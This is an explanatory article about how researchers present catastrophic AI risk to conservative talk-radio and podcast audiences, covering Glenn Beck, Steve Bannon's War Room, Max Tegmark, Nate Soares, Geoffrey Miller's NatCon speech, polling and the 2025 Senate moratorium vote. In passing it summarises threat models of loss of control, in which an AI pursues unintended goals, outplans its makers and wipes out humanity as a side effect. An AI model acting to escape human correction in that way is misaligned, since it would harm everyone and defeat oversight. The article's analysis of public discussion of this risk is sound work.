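# Explaining Catastrophic AI Risk to General and Conservative Audiences on Podcasts and Talk Radio

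## The claim, the audience and the two formats

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control, because people misuse it or because of what the AI itself does. For years, a small circle of researchers, philosophers and technology workers discussed this risk mostly among themselves. Since 2023, and much more since 2025, some of them have spoken about it to the general public. In the United States, their audience now includes listeners of conservative talk radio and podcasts. Glenn Beck and Steve Bannon, two of the best-known hosts on the right, have both had AI safety researchers on their shows.

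We can learn what the guest said from a recording of such a show, but not whether anybody believed it. Guests are poor judges of this because they mostly hear from people who liked them.

### The argument

In brief, the argument is that several companies intend to build AI more capable than people, nobody knows how to control such a system reliably, and the result could therefore be a catastrophe.

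The companies state the aim openly. Its most ambitious form is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. The claim about control surprises newcomers more, because most people picture software as a list of instructions that somebody wrote. Engineers instead build a modern AI system by training a huge network of numbers on enormous quantities of text and other data until it performs well. They cannot simply read off from those numbers what the system will do in a situation they never tried. If the system ends up pursuing something its makers did not intend, and is better than they are at planning, persuasion and computer security, they may be unable to correct, stop or direct it. Researchers call that situation loss of control, and it could happen without the system being hostile to people. Existential risk is narrower than catastrophic risk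 and covers only outcomes that would end humanity or permanently destroy its power over its own future.

The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks*, a short guide from an American non-profit, summarizes the claim in two sentences: many experts expect AIs much smarter and more powerful than us before long, and "there's a good chance that we won't be able to control what they do". The summary does not use the word "catastrophe" and leaves the listener to infer it.

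Most of the guide is about what to say around those two sentences. Speakers should replace "AI alignment" with "keeping AIs under human control" and "existential risk" with "human extinction" or "worst-case outcomes". They should open with something everybody wants, such as safe cars and medicines, and point to real incidents, such as deepfake frauds that fooled executives, before discussing future systems. They should admit uncertainty, since the experts disagree. They should also listen first, because somebody who worries about unemployment may really be worried about losing control over their own life, which is close to the researchers' worry.

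This is sensible advice, but it is only advice. The Center for AI Safety cites no message test in support of it, that is, no study in which researchers show people different wordings or arguments and compare their reactions. (One variety, the dial test, has participants turn a dial moment by moment as they listen, to show approval or disapproval.)

The same organisation had earlier published a one-sentence statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) records that on May 30, 2023, scientists and executives declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but nobody from Meta's leadership did. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk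 of extinction'* (2023), the organisers explained that they kept the statement short because people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short sentence might open up discussion.

The 2023 sentence contains a conclusion and no reasons. Its force comes almost entirely from the names underneath.

### Frames, messengers and four kinds of success

A messenger's perceived motives and group affect whether people believe the message. A driver will more readily believe that she needs new brakes if she hears it from a neighbour with nothing to sell than from a garage that would charge her for them. An AI company's chief executive who warns about extinction is an odd case, because some listeners hear a confession and others hear a boast about how powerful the product is.

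A frame is the aspect of an issue that a speaker puts first. A town council can argue for the same lower speed limit by talking about children walking to school or about noise at night. Frames for AI include jobs, children, faith, national security and extinction. The jobs and children frames usually concern near-term harm, which people can already see or expect soon.

Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems people consider important, as distinct from what they think about it. Most residents may well say the library should open on Sundays if asked, but hardly any will choose a mayor based on it. Similarly, many people can be concerned about AI without ranking it high among the problems they consider important.

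An elite cue is a signal from a trusted political leader or host from which followers learn what position their side takes. For example, a voter who has never thought about water bonds might vote against a ballot measure on them because the governor she supports opposes it. Many people are in her position on a new and technical subject such as AI.

A broadcast can also backfire. A listener who hears talk of extinction may decide the guest is a crank and come away less concerned than before.

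It helps to be fussy about what "working" means here, because a broadcast can succeed or fail at four different things.

- **Attention:** people listened. Ratings and download counts measure this, and they are the easiest figures to get, so claims of success often rest on them.
- **Belief:** listeners now think the claim more likely to be true. Finding out takes a survey, and preferably a comparison group that did not hear the show.
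- **Policy support:** listeners favour some law, treaty or halt.
- **Action:** listeners write to a representative, give money or change a vote.

None of these stages guarantees the next. Someone can believe every word and still conclude that nothing can be done, so the Center for AI Safety tells speakers to offer hope and to mention that ordinary people can write to their elected representatives. People can also skip a stage. For example, a parent may support strict rules on chatbots for children without believing anything about superintelligence.

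### The radio segment and the long interview

Commercial talk radio hosts break several times an hour for advertisements, news and traffic, so a guest speaks in stretches of perhaps ten minutes, and may get only one. Callers may come on and argue. Part of the audience is driving and joins halfway through, so hosts keep restating who the guest is and what the point was. *Industry News*, from the talk radio trade publication Talkers, reports that AM/FM radio accounts for 53% of the time Americans spend listening to audio in the car.

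An argument with several steps is hard to make in this format. Suppose it has four steps, and a listener has an 80% chance of following and accepting each one. The chance of accepting all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. These numbers are invented, and people don't accept steps independently (someone who likes the guest will tend to accept them all), but every advertising break lowers the chance, as does tuning in late. A sensible guest adapts by giving the conclusion first, or by dropping steps and appealing to authority instead, saying that the people building AI are themselves afraid of it. That appeal fits into ten minutes, but it doesn't give the listener an answer when a relative asks why we can't just unplug the AI.

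Radio's advantage is listeners' trust in the host, whom they hear every weekday, often for years. A guest whom the host treats with respect gains some of that trust. The host's agreement works as an elite cue even for listeners who lost track of the argument. Callers' questions also show which step the audience is stuck on.

A podcast interview can run for two hours or more with far fewer interruptions. The host can ask about unplugging the AI, object to the answer, and hear a reply. Listeners can pause or go back. The guest therefore has a chance to get the whole chain of argument across, though mainly to people who were curious enough to choose the episode. The length also increases the risk of a stray remark about religion or politics, which a ten-minute slot would have left no time for. And much of the wider audience may only ever see a one-minute clip, which is too short for the whole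 argument.

Radio consultant Holland Cooke writes in *Monday Memo* that anyone can make a podcast, but appearing on broadcast radio makes a person seem "real". Cooke advises podcasters on getting onto the radio, so this is partly a sales pitch, but the claim is plausible for a guest the audience has never heard of.

The two formats overlap a good deal, since radio programmes also circulate as podcasts. Many leading hosts are on television too. Barrett Media's *Do National News Talk Radio Hosts Now Need a TV Companion* (2026) remarks that the top half of its ranking of national talk shows reads like a television guide. Clay Travis and Buck Sexton lead the ranking, followed by Sean Hannity, Beck and Megyn Kelly. Radio Online's *Conservative Podcasts See Significant Audience Growth* reports figures from the audience measurement company Edison Research. Between late 2024 and the second quarter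 of 2026, Beck's weekly podcast audience grew 11%, Hannity's grew 5% and Kelly's more than doubled. Others shrank, with Ben Shapiro's down 19%, so a guest who reached a big show in 2024 might reach a different number of people there now.

### Who is listening

Podcasts have only just caught up. Pew Research Center's *Study shows Americans now listen to podcasts more than talk radio* (2026), again drawing on Edison Research, reports that in 2025 podcasts took 40% of Americans' spoken-word listening time and talk radio 39%, the first time podcasts had come out ahead. For news in particular, radio still reaches more people. Pew Research Center's *News Platform Fact Sheet* (2026), from a survey of 5,166 adults in August 2026, gives these shares of people who get news from each source often or sometimes:

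| Group | Radio | Podcasts |
|---|---|---|
| All U.S. adults | 43% | 32% |
| Republicans and leaners | 47% | 34% |
| Democrats and leaners | 41% | 31% |
| Ages 18–29 | 28% | 37% |
| Ages 30–49 | 41% | 37% |
| Ages 50–64 | 56% | 30% |
| Ages 65 and over | 46% | 22% |

The age gap in this table is much bigger than the party gap, but the table probably understates how far talk radio leans Republican. "Radio" here means all radio, including public stations and the headlines between songs, and 32% of Democrats regularly get news from NPR, the public radio network. The party gap is wider for daily listening. The American Press Institute found that 31% of Republicans and 17% of Democrats get news from radio at least daily. Individual conservative talk shows reach almost no Democrats. In 2019, according to Pew Research Center's *Share of Americans who got news from each outlet*, Hannity's radio show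 reached 19% of Republicans and 1% of Democrats, and Rush Limbaugh's reached 17% and 1%. These figures are old and Limbaugh has since died, but the basic pattern is unlikely to have reversed.

Republicans and Democrats differ more in how much they trust what they hear on podcasts than in how much they listen. Pew Research Center's *Podcasts and News Fact Sheet*, based on an August 2025 survey, reports that among people who get news from podcasts, 31% of Republicans trust it more than news from other sources, compared with 15% of Democrats. People who get news from podcasts also have some interest in explanation, as 69% at least sometimes hear podcasts that mainly explain one issue in depth, slightly more than the 61% who hear opinion-based shows.

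Pew Research Center's *The Political Gap in Americans' News Sources*, a March 2025 survey covering 30 outlets, found that more Republicans distrust than trust most of them. For example, 58% distrust CNN and 21% trust it. These findings suggest that a researcher who warns about AI only on CNN and in *The New York Times* will reach a minority of Republicans, through outlets that many Republicans distrust. By contrast, 22% of Republicans regularly get news from Joe Rogan's podcast, and 31% trust it.

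Religious broadcasting is another way to reach these audiences. Pew Research Center's *Religious Radio Across America* (2026) found that 18% of adults listen to religious talk shows, and that religious stations devoted mainly to talk carry a little over four hours a day of political and social content. But of those who ever hear such content in religious programming, more dislike it (32%) than like it (20%).

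### The right is divided over AI

"Conservative audiences" is a loose label. Pew Research Center's *News source use varies widely across the political typology groups* sorts the public into nine groups with different news habits, including Faith First Conservatives, the Unconventional Right and the No Apologies Right. The divisions over AI extend into the White House. *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House's AI Divide With Steve Bannon* (Perrotta, 2026) summarises an interview on Bannon's programme in which Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell, White House correspondent for the conservative outlet The Daily Signal, described four coalitions competing for President Trump's attention.

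Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible with few legal limits, and Mitchell named the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen as their leader. Mitchell said the other three coalitions are united against them, though for different reasons. Populists want to protect jobs and rebuild manufacturing. National security conservatives worry about Chinese influence in AI. Pro-family groups, whose concerns many religious conservatives share, point to suicides, chatbots that manipulate children and AI-made pornography.

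This account comes from one reporter, speaking on the show of a man with a stake in the fight, and it probably makes the opposition look tidier than it is. Fear of China, in particular, motivates some of the opposition but is also the standard argument for building AI faster. Loss of control is not the leading concern of any of the four. A researcher who comes to talk about it finds people who already distrust the AI companies for other reasons, and has to decide whether to begin with those reasons or with extinction.

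People in AI safety describe their own field as leaning left, and for a long time its advocates paid little attention to any of these groups. Some changed their minds partly because Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress from January 2025, so a campaign for a federal law or a treaty needed some Republican support. Advocates who pressed for outreach that year also complained that too many of their colleagues were atheists who treated religion with open contempt, which is a poor way to begin a conversation with a Christian audience about AI risk.

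There was also a defensive reason. If AI safety came to look like a left-wing cause, Republican leaders would start to oppose it, and Republicans with no view on superintelligence would take their leaders' opposition as a cue. That outcome looked avoidable because the populist and pro-family camps already wanted limits on AI companies. But other conservatives also had access to the president, and by Perrotta's account of the interview, Mitchell said that Big Tech was already pouring money into fighting regulation.

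## Glenn Beck and Steve Bannon as hosts to AI safety researchers

People in AI safety were already arguing about conservative shows in 2023, when a member of an online forum where many of them write proposed that Eliezer Yudkowsky go on Glenn Beck's programme. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everybody. Beck had just run two hour-long segments on AI within a month, one of them an interview with the technology critic Tristan Harris, and had not scoffed at talk of extinction. He said he had tried to book scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, but that they had declined for political reasons.

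The proposer's hope was quite specific: Beck's listeners include many retirees, and retirees vote and write to their members of Congress.

One commenter objected that liberals and progressives run most American institutions and would take the field less seriously if its researchers went on Beck's show. Others feared that AI safety would become a Republican cause, and that people would then choose their view of it by party and stop listening to arguments. The most pessimistic argument was that any cause can win the support of only one party, so a cause that needs the government to restrain a powerful industry should choose the Democrats and stay away from Beck.

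Defenders answered that liberals don't watch Beck, so few would notice, and that a scientist who comes across well on a conservative show becomes more attractive to a liberal one. They also argued that if researchers speak only on neutral and liberal shows, conservatives will first hear of AI risk as something liberals believe. Somebody countered the one-party rule by pointing out that both parties had grown wary of China. A few people suggested compromises, such as briefing Beck in private or going on neutral shows first.

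Much of this depends on a guess about which way the subject would drift politically if nobody did anything. An appearance on Beck's show would push the subject to the right if it would otherwise have stayed neutral, but back towards the middle if it was already heading left. By July 2025 at least one person on the forum thought it was heading left, or at least towards opposition to Trump. Another, who had predicted harm in 2023, now called the idea great and said they had since done it themselves and had probably been wrong before. Ordinary voters had not split much in the meantime. Salon cited a recent Pew survey in which 64% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans worried that regulation of AI would not go far enough.

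### What Beck's listeners had already heard

Beck did not need to be persuaded about AI risk. His 2012 book *Cowards* ends with a chapter called "Adapt or Die: The Coming Intelligence Explosion". *Glenn Beck discusses the Singularity, cites SI researchers* records that the chapter drew on people from the Singularity Institute, the earlier name of Yudkowsky's organisation. The chapter opens with a time traveller who lands in England in 1678 and shows a group of scientists an iPhone. The phone plays Beethoven on request and then puts through a video call to the traveller's mother in Hawaii. The story is a friendly introduction that gives readers a sense of how far a technology might exceed what the people looking at it can understand.

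By 2025 Beck was covering AI often, and his tone had darkened. In *BLOOD-CHILLING*, published by The Blaze, the media company he founded, he asks the chatbot Grok 3 about its own future, and it replies that it is still his "cosmic buddy", for now. In another monologue, transcribed on his website, he responded to Mark Zuckerberg, who had said that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants about fifteen, and that AI companions might help. Beck replied that social media had made people lonely, and now the same company was offering the remedy. He talked about being a recovering alcoholic who had learned which of his friends were real. AI, he said, "cannot, must not, and will never be your friend", because a company that supplies your friends can manipulate you through them.

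Superintelligence doesn't come into that argument at all. A listener needs only a memory of Facebook and perhaps a teenager in the house.

In April 2025 Beck hosted Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had given up a great deal of money in company shares by leaving OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The Blaze's *‘Permanent dystopia’* (2025) reports that Kokotajlo described superintelligence as the stated goal of AI companies' chief executives. Beck remarked that this sounded like a film everybody has seen. Kokotajlo said that the companies' founders had seen those films too, and that some of them started out believing the technology might kill everyone. He had expected OpenAI to put serious work into controlling AI smarter than its makers, saw little of it, and quit.

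Kokotajlo's story suits radio well. It takes about a minute to tell, and a man who gave up a fortune has no obvious reason to exaggerate. But listeners have to take his word for the claim that most needs explaining, "we don't know how to control it," because he gave it as his reason for leaving and didn't set out to prove it.

Beck's own warnings grew more urgent that summer. After Elon Musk's xAI unveiled Grok 4 on July 9, he told listeners this would be the last year "before things get really weird". According to The Blaze's *The countdown to artificial superintelligence begins* (2025), he said this was no ordinary product launch and compared the coming AI to an alien life form and people to ants. The article was entered into the record of a House hearing on July 16, four days after it appeared, though this doesn't show that any member read it.

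### Max Tegmark's four steps

Max Tegmark, a physics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI. When he came on Beck's programme in late 2025, regular listeners already knew that the companies were trying to build superintelligence and that some of the people involved were frightened. Beck asked him, "So how do you stop it?"

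Tegmark gave four answers, which The Blaze wrote up as a list.

1. **Stop believing it is inevitable.** Tegmark called inevitability the lobbyists' "number one psy-op trick". His counterexample was human cloning, which is feasible but which nobody practises, because people around the world decided that they might lose control over their own species.
2. **Prefer control to a race.** To the objection that China will build superintelligence if America doesn't, he answered that neither government wants to hand its power to a machine.
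3. **Regulate AI companies like everybody else.** Medicines once went on sale without checks, and the sedative thalidomide, which doctors gave to pregnant women, caused terrible birth defects. Exempting AI companies from safety standards, Tegmark said, amounts to "corporate welfare".
4. **Speak up.** Most people dislike the race but think they are powerless or fear that others will call them Luddites. He pointed them to his institute's petition.

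The second answer matters most to this audience because fear of China is the usual conservative reason for building AI faster. Tegmark argues that both governments want to keep their power, and that a superintelligence would take power away from whoever built it. If both premises hold, neither country can win the race, and a patriot has no reason to run it. An accelerationist will reject the second premise, expecting the machine to obey its builder, in which case the race can be won. The argument therefore depends on whether people could control such a system. In The Blaze's account, the only support for the claim that they couldn't is the phrase "suicide race" and a picture of humans enslaved to a digital master, with no explanation of how that would happen.

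The thalidomide story needs correcting. The Blaze reports over 100,000 severe birth defects, but most estimates are nearer 10,000. American law already required drug makers to give the government evidence of safety. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, found the evidence for thalidomide inadequate and kept it off the American market. The true history supports Tegmark's argument better than the show's version, because Kelsey's review worked before the disaster reached the country.

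Beck framed AI in religious terms, saying that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, "believes he's creating God" and that plenty of people in Silicon Valley want to meet a god of their own making. The Blaze's writer ties this to Altman's 2017 essay "The Merge", about fusing people with machines, and describes Tegmark as equally disturbed by it. But Tegmark's own four answers contain no theology. He spoke about drug safety, corporate welfare and national power, in terms a conservative could accept without religious faith.

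Beck added a motive. To a Christian listener, a man who tries to make a god is committing one of the oldest sins, and following the story takes no technical knowledge. But the researchers' argument doesn't need a motive, because kind and modest engineers could also build a system they cannot control. A listener who mainly heard the part about Altman could reasonably conclude that the danger is Altman's pride, and that AI would be safe with a humbler man in charge. Beck's last words on the subject more or less returned to the researchers' version: "This is the end of humanity if we lose control of our technology."

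Beck did not stick to that version. In a May 2026 conversation with his fellow host Allie Beth Stuckey, he dwelt on what Hitler could have done with today's surveillance and data collection, and The Blaze presented the interview alongside speculation about the Antichrist. Tyranny by people who have AI is also a catastrophic risk, but it differs from losing control of the AI and requires different remedies.

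### The Statement on Superintelligence and the poll released with it

The petition Beck urged listeners to sign was the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on October 22, 2025. According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

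The 2025 text goes much further than the 2023 sentence about extinction, whose signatories asked only that governments treat the risk as a priority. Several heads of AI companies could sign the 2023 sentence and continue their work, but a company that signs the 2025 text in good faith has to stop working towards its stated goal.

The drafters also made it easier for people with different worries to sign. A short preamble lists the concerns, starting with people becoming economically obsolete, then the loss of freedom, dignity and control, then national security, and finally extinction. Beck and Bannon signed, as did Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to President Obama. Bannon's show, War Room, ran an episode on the Statement the same month. Dastin (2025), in *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent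 AI ban*, took Bannon's support as a sign of potentially growing unease on the populist right, at a time when people with ties to Silicon Valley held influential posts under Trump.

Almost 65,000 people had signed by the time the Future of Life Institute thanked its newsletter readers, and the count later reached 71,390. Nobody knows how many of them came from Beck or Bannon. Even if all of them did, they would be a small fraction of either man's following, but signing is at least an action, and few broadcasts about AI have produced any action that can be counted.

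Three days before the Statement, the institute had published a poll to go with it. On Beck's show, Tegmark said that "less than 5%" of Americans want a race to superintelligence. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a trivially different figure, with 5% wanting advanced AI developed "as quickly as possible". Not all of the other 95% want a ban, though a listener might assume they do. In the poll, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever, including 30% who said never.

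Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report from the firm that ran the survey, shows how the pollsters reached their results. They questioned 2,000 adults between September 29 and October 5. Before asking about superhuman AI, they described what it could do, including improve itself, and said that many researchers think it could follow human-level AI within months or even weeks. They added that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks. This description is fairly even-handed, but most Americans have never had the matter explained to them this way, so the answers reflect what people think just after a briefing. In that respect, the respondents are more like people who have just heard a podcast interview than like the general public.

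Respondents also agreed rather readily with the policies, which they rated separately. Slow, heavily regulated development had 73% support, and an immediate pause had 64%. Regulating AI the way governments regulate software came third overall, ahead of the pause. Someone who backs all of these generally wants more caution but probably has no settled view on what Congress should do.

The findings on party are mixed for anyone hoping to reach the right. Heavily regulated development was the most popular approach among both Republicans and Democrats. But Republicans made up 47% of the 16% who would let companies go ahead with superhuman AI, either as fast as possible or in the normal course of business. University researchers were the most commonly trusted source of guidance on AI safety, but about one in five people trusted nobody, including 29% of conservatives and 31% of Republican women.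 A professor's title won't do much to persuade those listeners, but a host they have followed for twenty years might, which is a good reason for researchers to go on Beck's show.

### Bannon's War Room

Beck mostly explains and warns. But according to Nguyen in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, Bannon built War Room to get his audience to pressure Republican politicians while a vote is still open.

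Joe Allen, War Room's technology editor, is the show's specialist on AI. He wrote *Dark Aeon*, a book against transhumanism (the belief that people should use technology to exceed the present limits of their bodies and minds), and Bannon wrote the foreword. Allen interviews people from outside the MAGA movement, such as the psychologist Geoffrey Miller, and restates their points in terms that War Room's audience shares. He told Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that AI developers are engaged in one of "the most blasphemous endeavors" imaginable, because they first copy the human mind and then try to make something greater, a "de facto God". He added that this should disturb a committed atheist too.

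Allen is more measured than those quotations suggest. He complained to Salon that the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones takes the idea of runaway AI "entirely too seriously", while many mainstream conservatives don't know or don't care about it. Between the two, he saw many traditional Christians, Jews and Muslims who are deeply apprehensive about jobs, surveillance or blasphemy. A researcher on War Room has a chance of reaching these people.

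Bannon's own account centres on villains. On War Room in the spring of 2025 he called the leaders of the AI industry "the four horsemen of the apocalypse", naming Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He said they were about to bring on the most radical change in human history for money, power and the hope of living forever. Allen did not think Bannon meant the horsemen literally, but thought he did mean it when he called transhumanism a blasphemy against the Holy Spirit.

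Bannon gave a longer version to Jon Stokes, a technology writer and AI company co-founder, for Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion*. He called AI "the central issue of our time" and said the underlying question is "Who controls the country?", the "tech bros" or the American people. He also said that "we are summoning the demon". The phrase is from a 2014 interview by Musk, one of the horsemen Bannon was warning against.

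The researchers agree with much of this. They too say that a handful of companies are making a decision for everyone else without asking, and they quote the same executives. Bannon told Stokes that "you can't unwind this", and superintelligence does differ from most other technological dangers in that there may be no second attempt.

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went on War Room while promoting the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. In Stokes's summary of their case, an AI that can improve itself far surpasses human intelligence and then wipes people out, probably as a side effect of pursuing a goal we might not understand. The AI in this scenario doesn't hate anyone, and its makers may have meant well.

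If the four AI company leaders Bannon criticizes handed their companies to a board of churchgoing Americans chosen by the voters, most of his complaint would be met, but Soares's would remain because the new board would know no better than the old leaders how to control what it was building. Bannon said in July 2025 that he wasn't against AI, only against "a completely unregulated AI driven by four people" who did not put the country first. A listener who agrees with that could support a superintelligence project run by the right people. Yet three months later Bannon signed a statement against anyone building superintelligence. He seems to hold both views, and nobody has measured which one his audience came away with.

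A host who is fighting a class of people may also use any argument that might hurt them. Stokes says that Bannon will gladly tell reporters that data centres are draining the aquifers. By Stokes's figures, data centres account for about 0.2% of American freshwater consumption, and AI for only part of that. Stokes is not a neutral judge, since he sells AI tools and doesn't believe in superintelligence. But if he is right about the water, listeners who check Bannon's claim may trust later ones less, including any that Soares makes.

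War Room's guests also disagree about jobs. The conservative author Wynton Hall told the show's audience that fear of AI job losses serves the cause of wealth redistribution. His suspicion has some logic, since people who expect permanent mass unemployment are more likely to let the state pay everyone an income. Job loss is usually a gentler opening for a researcher than extinction, but listeners who have accepted Hall's warning will hear it as the first move towards socialism. Yet populists who want to protect workers, including Bannon, need people to take the threat to jobs seriously.

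### The fight over the moratorium

The strongest claim for the influence of these shows concerns a Senate vote on July 1, 2025. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas had been pushing for a provision in President Trump's tax and spending bill that would ban states from regulating AI for ten years. To satisfy the rules for budget bills, he tied the ban to federal broadband funding, which states would risk losing if they regulated AI. The House had already passed a version of the ban.

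Opposition had been growing for weeks. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene announced in early June that she had voted for the bill without knowing the provision was in it, and would vote against it next time. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now* reports that 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states opposed the provision, though Nguyen puts the number of attorneys general at 37. On the last weekend of June, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the provision's most prominent Republican critic, agreed with Cruz on a compromise of five years with some exceptions, which seemed to settle the matter.

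Nguyen reconstructs what happened next largely from interviews with the participants. At eight on Monday morning, Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer and activist, called Bannon and asked for the first hour of War Room. For much of the day, the two of them and their guests denounced what they called "AI amnesty" and told listeners to contact their senators. Bannon also called Blackburn and promised his audience's support if she backed out. Around six that evening, Bannon announced on air that she had. Blackburn confirmed it at eight, and an hour later she filed an amendment to remove the provision altogether. Meanwhile, Davis lobbied the White House to stay silent. According to AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025), he texted Trump directly. Trump said nothing, and at about four in the morning the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the provision.

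Republican staffers and technology lobbyists told Nguyen this was entirely the work of Bannon and Davis. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute said it happened basically as the two men described.

All of these witnesses had a stake in the story. Bannon and Davis were claiming a victory. The lobbyists had just lost, and a sudden ambush was a better excuse than weeks of failing to win over their own side. The Future of Life Institute wanted allies on the right. After Nguyen's article came out, Blackburn's office disputed that Bannon had talked her out of the deal.

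Three other accounts spread the credit much more widely, and none mentions Beck. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) lists governors, attorneys general, unions, faith groups and more than 100 consumer and child advocacy organisations. It also offers another explanation for Blackburn's change of mind: advocacy groups had found a loophole in the compromise that could have removed Tennessee's protections for children and artists. In The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America called pressure from a wide range of groups the key to the defeat. Adam Thierer, the scholar at the R Street Institute think tank who first proposed the moratorium, told AP that Republican hostility to Big Tech had made the difference.

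The fight was closer than the 99 to 1 vote suggests. Neil Chilson, quoted in *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*, explained that Republican leaders knew they had lost and arranged a unanimous vote to spare everyone embarrassment, but Thom Tillis voted the other way. Republicans had 53 seats, and Josh Hawley and Rand Paul already opposed the provision, which left 51 in favour. Blackburn's switch made it 50 to 50, and the amendment to strike the provision would have failed on a tie. Susan Collins then became the 51st vote for striking it.

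In a contest that close, several things could each have been decisive. Without the governors and attorneys general, Blackburn would have had no revolt to rejoin, and without a push on the last day she might have stuck to her deal. Davis says that 3,000 people made 9,000 contacts with Senate offices. Spread evenly, that is 90 per senator, or about 170 if they all went to Republicans, which is enough for an office to notice but not enough to overwhelm it. The private calls to Blackburn and the White House may have mattered as much as anything on air, although people took those calls partly because of the show's audience. War Room probably helped turn a near-certain defeat into a narrow win, but it could not have done so alone.

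But the vote was not a victory for the argument about loss of control. According to the same post, whose writer worries most about extinction, hardly anyone in the fight mentioned catastrophic risk aloud, except for a few people such as the podcaster Joe Rogan. Blackburn spoke of "kids, creators, and conservatives". Others talked about copyright, privacy and states' rights. Greene came closest to raising catastrophic risk when she wrote that nobody knows what AI will be capable of in ten years.

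The post's author concluded from this that advocates can list every objection anybody might have when they want to kill a bad bill, since each senator needs only one reason to vote no. But to pass a good bill, in the author's view, advocates have to explain what they are really afraid of, or they will end up with a law about something else. A commenter drew the opposite conclusion, that if borrowed concerns can win over a Senate majority in a day, advocates should obviously use them to support a good bill too. The moratorium fight isn't evidence for either view, because it didn't involve an attempt to pass a good bill.

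In August 2025, technology companies and investors pledged $200 million to political committees that would target politicians sceptical of AI. By November, UnHerd (2025) was reporting an attempt to add the moratorium to a defence bill, with Bannon again among the opponents. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that Trump's allies in the industry persuaded him in May 2026 to drop a planned order on AI, although much of his movement wanted regulation.

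## Geoffrey Miller's speech to the National Conservatism Conference

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico, gave a fifteen-minute talk titled "Artificial Superintelligence would ruin everything" at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington in the first week of September 2025. The speech shows what he chose to say unprompted, which a radio recording shows only partly because the host chooses most of the questions. NatCon is the main annual meeting of the nationalist wing of the American right, and JD Vance made his name partly by speaking there. Miller published the full text soon afterwards as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (geoffreymiller, 2025), so that people in AI safety could see how he had approached it.

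About 1,200 people had registered for the conference, including government staffers and leading figures from conservative news channels, magazines and podcasts. Miller reports that his speech drew a lot of follow-up from conservative media, including a short interview with Joe Allen of War Room. Although it was written for a conference, the speech is the closest available text to a complete script for such an interview.

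### Five things to lose

A state university professor can expect some suspicion from a conservative audience, and Miller addressed it before arguing his case about AI. He praised his listeners for respecting their ancestors and loving their nation, and said he was "a conservative, a patriot, and a parent", one of four or five conservatives left in academia. He said he had followed AI for 35 years and had two toddlers, who might face dangerous superintelligence before they finished high school.

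He then called superintelligence "a false god" and said it threatened his audience's survival, their children's education, their work, marriage and faith.

The extinction argument comes under survival and takes up about a seventh of the talk. Miller made the familiar point that nobody understands modern AI systems or knows how to make them serve human interests. To convey their scale, he said that training produces more than a trillion numbers, which would take a person 130,000 years to read aloud (about four seconds a number, without sleep). He then cited extinction warnings from Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, hundreds of other researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. He compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette and said the experts only disagree about whether the revolver holds one round or five.

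Miller didn't explain why a system that nobody understands would kill everyone, when it might simply be unreliable. He relied instead on the list of names, as the 2023 statement on extinction did, and he exaggerated it. He said that "every single CEO of a major AI company" had given such a warning, but the four he named don't include Meta's, and nobody from Meta's leadership signed the 2023 statement.

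Miller also claimed that the more people know about AI, the more likely they think extinction is. One reader objected that thousands of people who build AI for a living know a great deal about it and keep building it. Miller conceded that he should have said "the more you know about AI risks and AI safety". The reader replied that people who are already afraid of AI tend to read more about its risks, so the reading may not be what frightens them. Miller had no data to settle this, and a hostile interviewer could exploit that.

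Miller then said that when he talks about extinction, "many people seem weirdly unconcerned", because the risk strikes them as speculative or distant. So he spent most of his time on what would happen if superintelligence didn't kill anyone and the industry got its best case, which gave listeners four reasons to agree with him that don't depend on extinction. Later polling fits his impression that many people are unconcerned. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of registered voters thought extinction from AI likely, while only 6% put AI among their top two issues.

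Miller first discussed education, appealing to conservatives' distrust of elites who want to shape other people's children. He said students already use AI to cheat in every class, and that he has had to "go medieval" and give tests on paper. The industry proposes a brilliant personal AI tutor for each child, but Miller asked whose values it would teach. He asked the audience to choose between national conservatism, family values and Christianity, or "Bay Area leftist, secular, globalist, transhumanist values", and told them they knew the answer.

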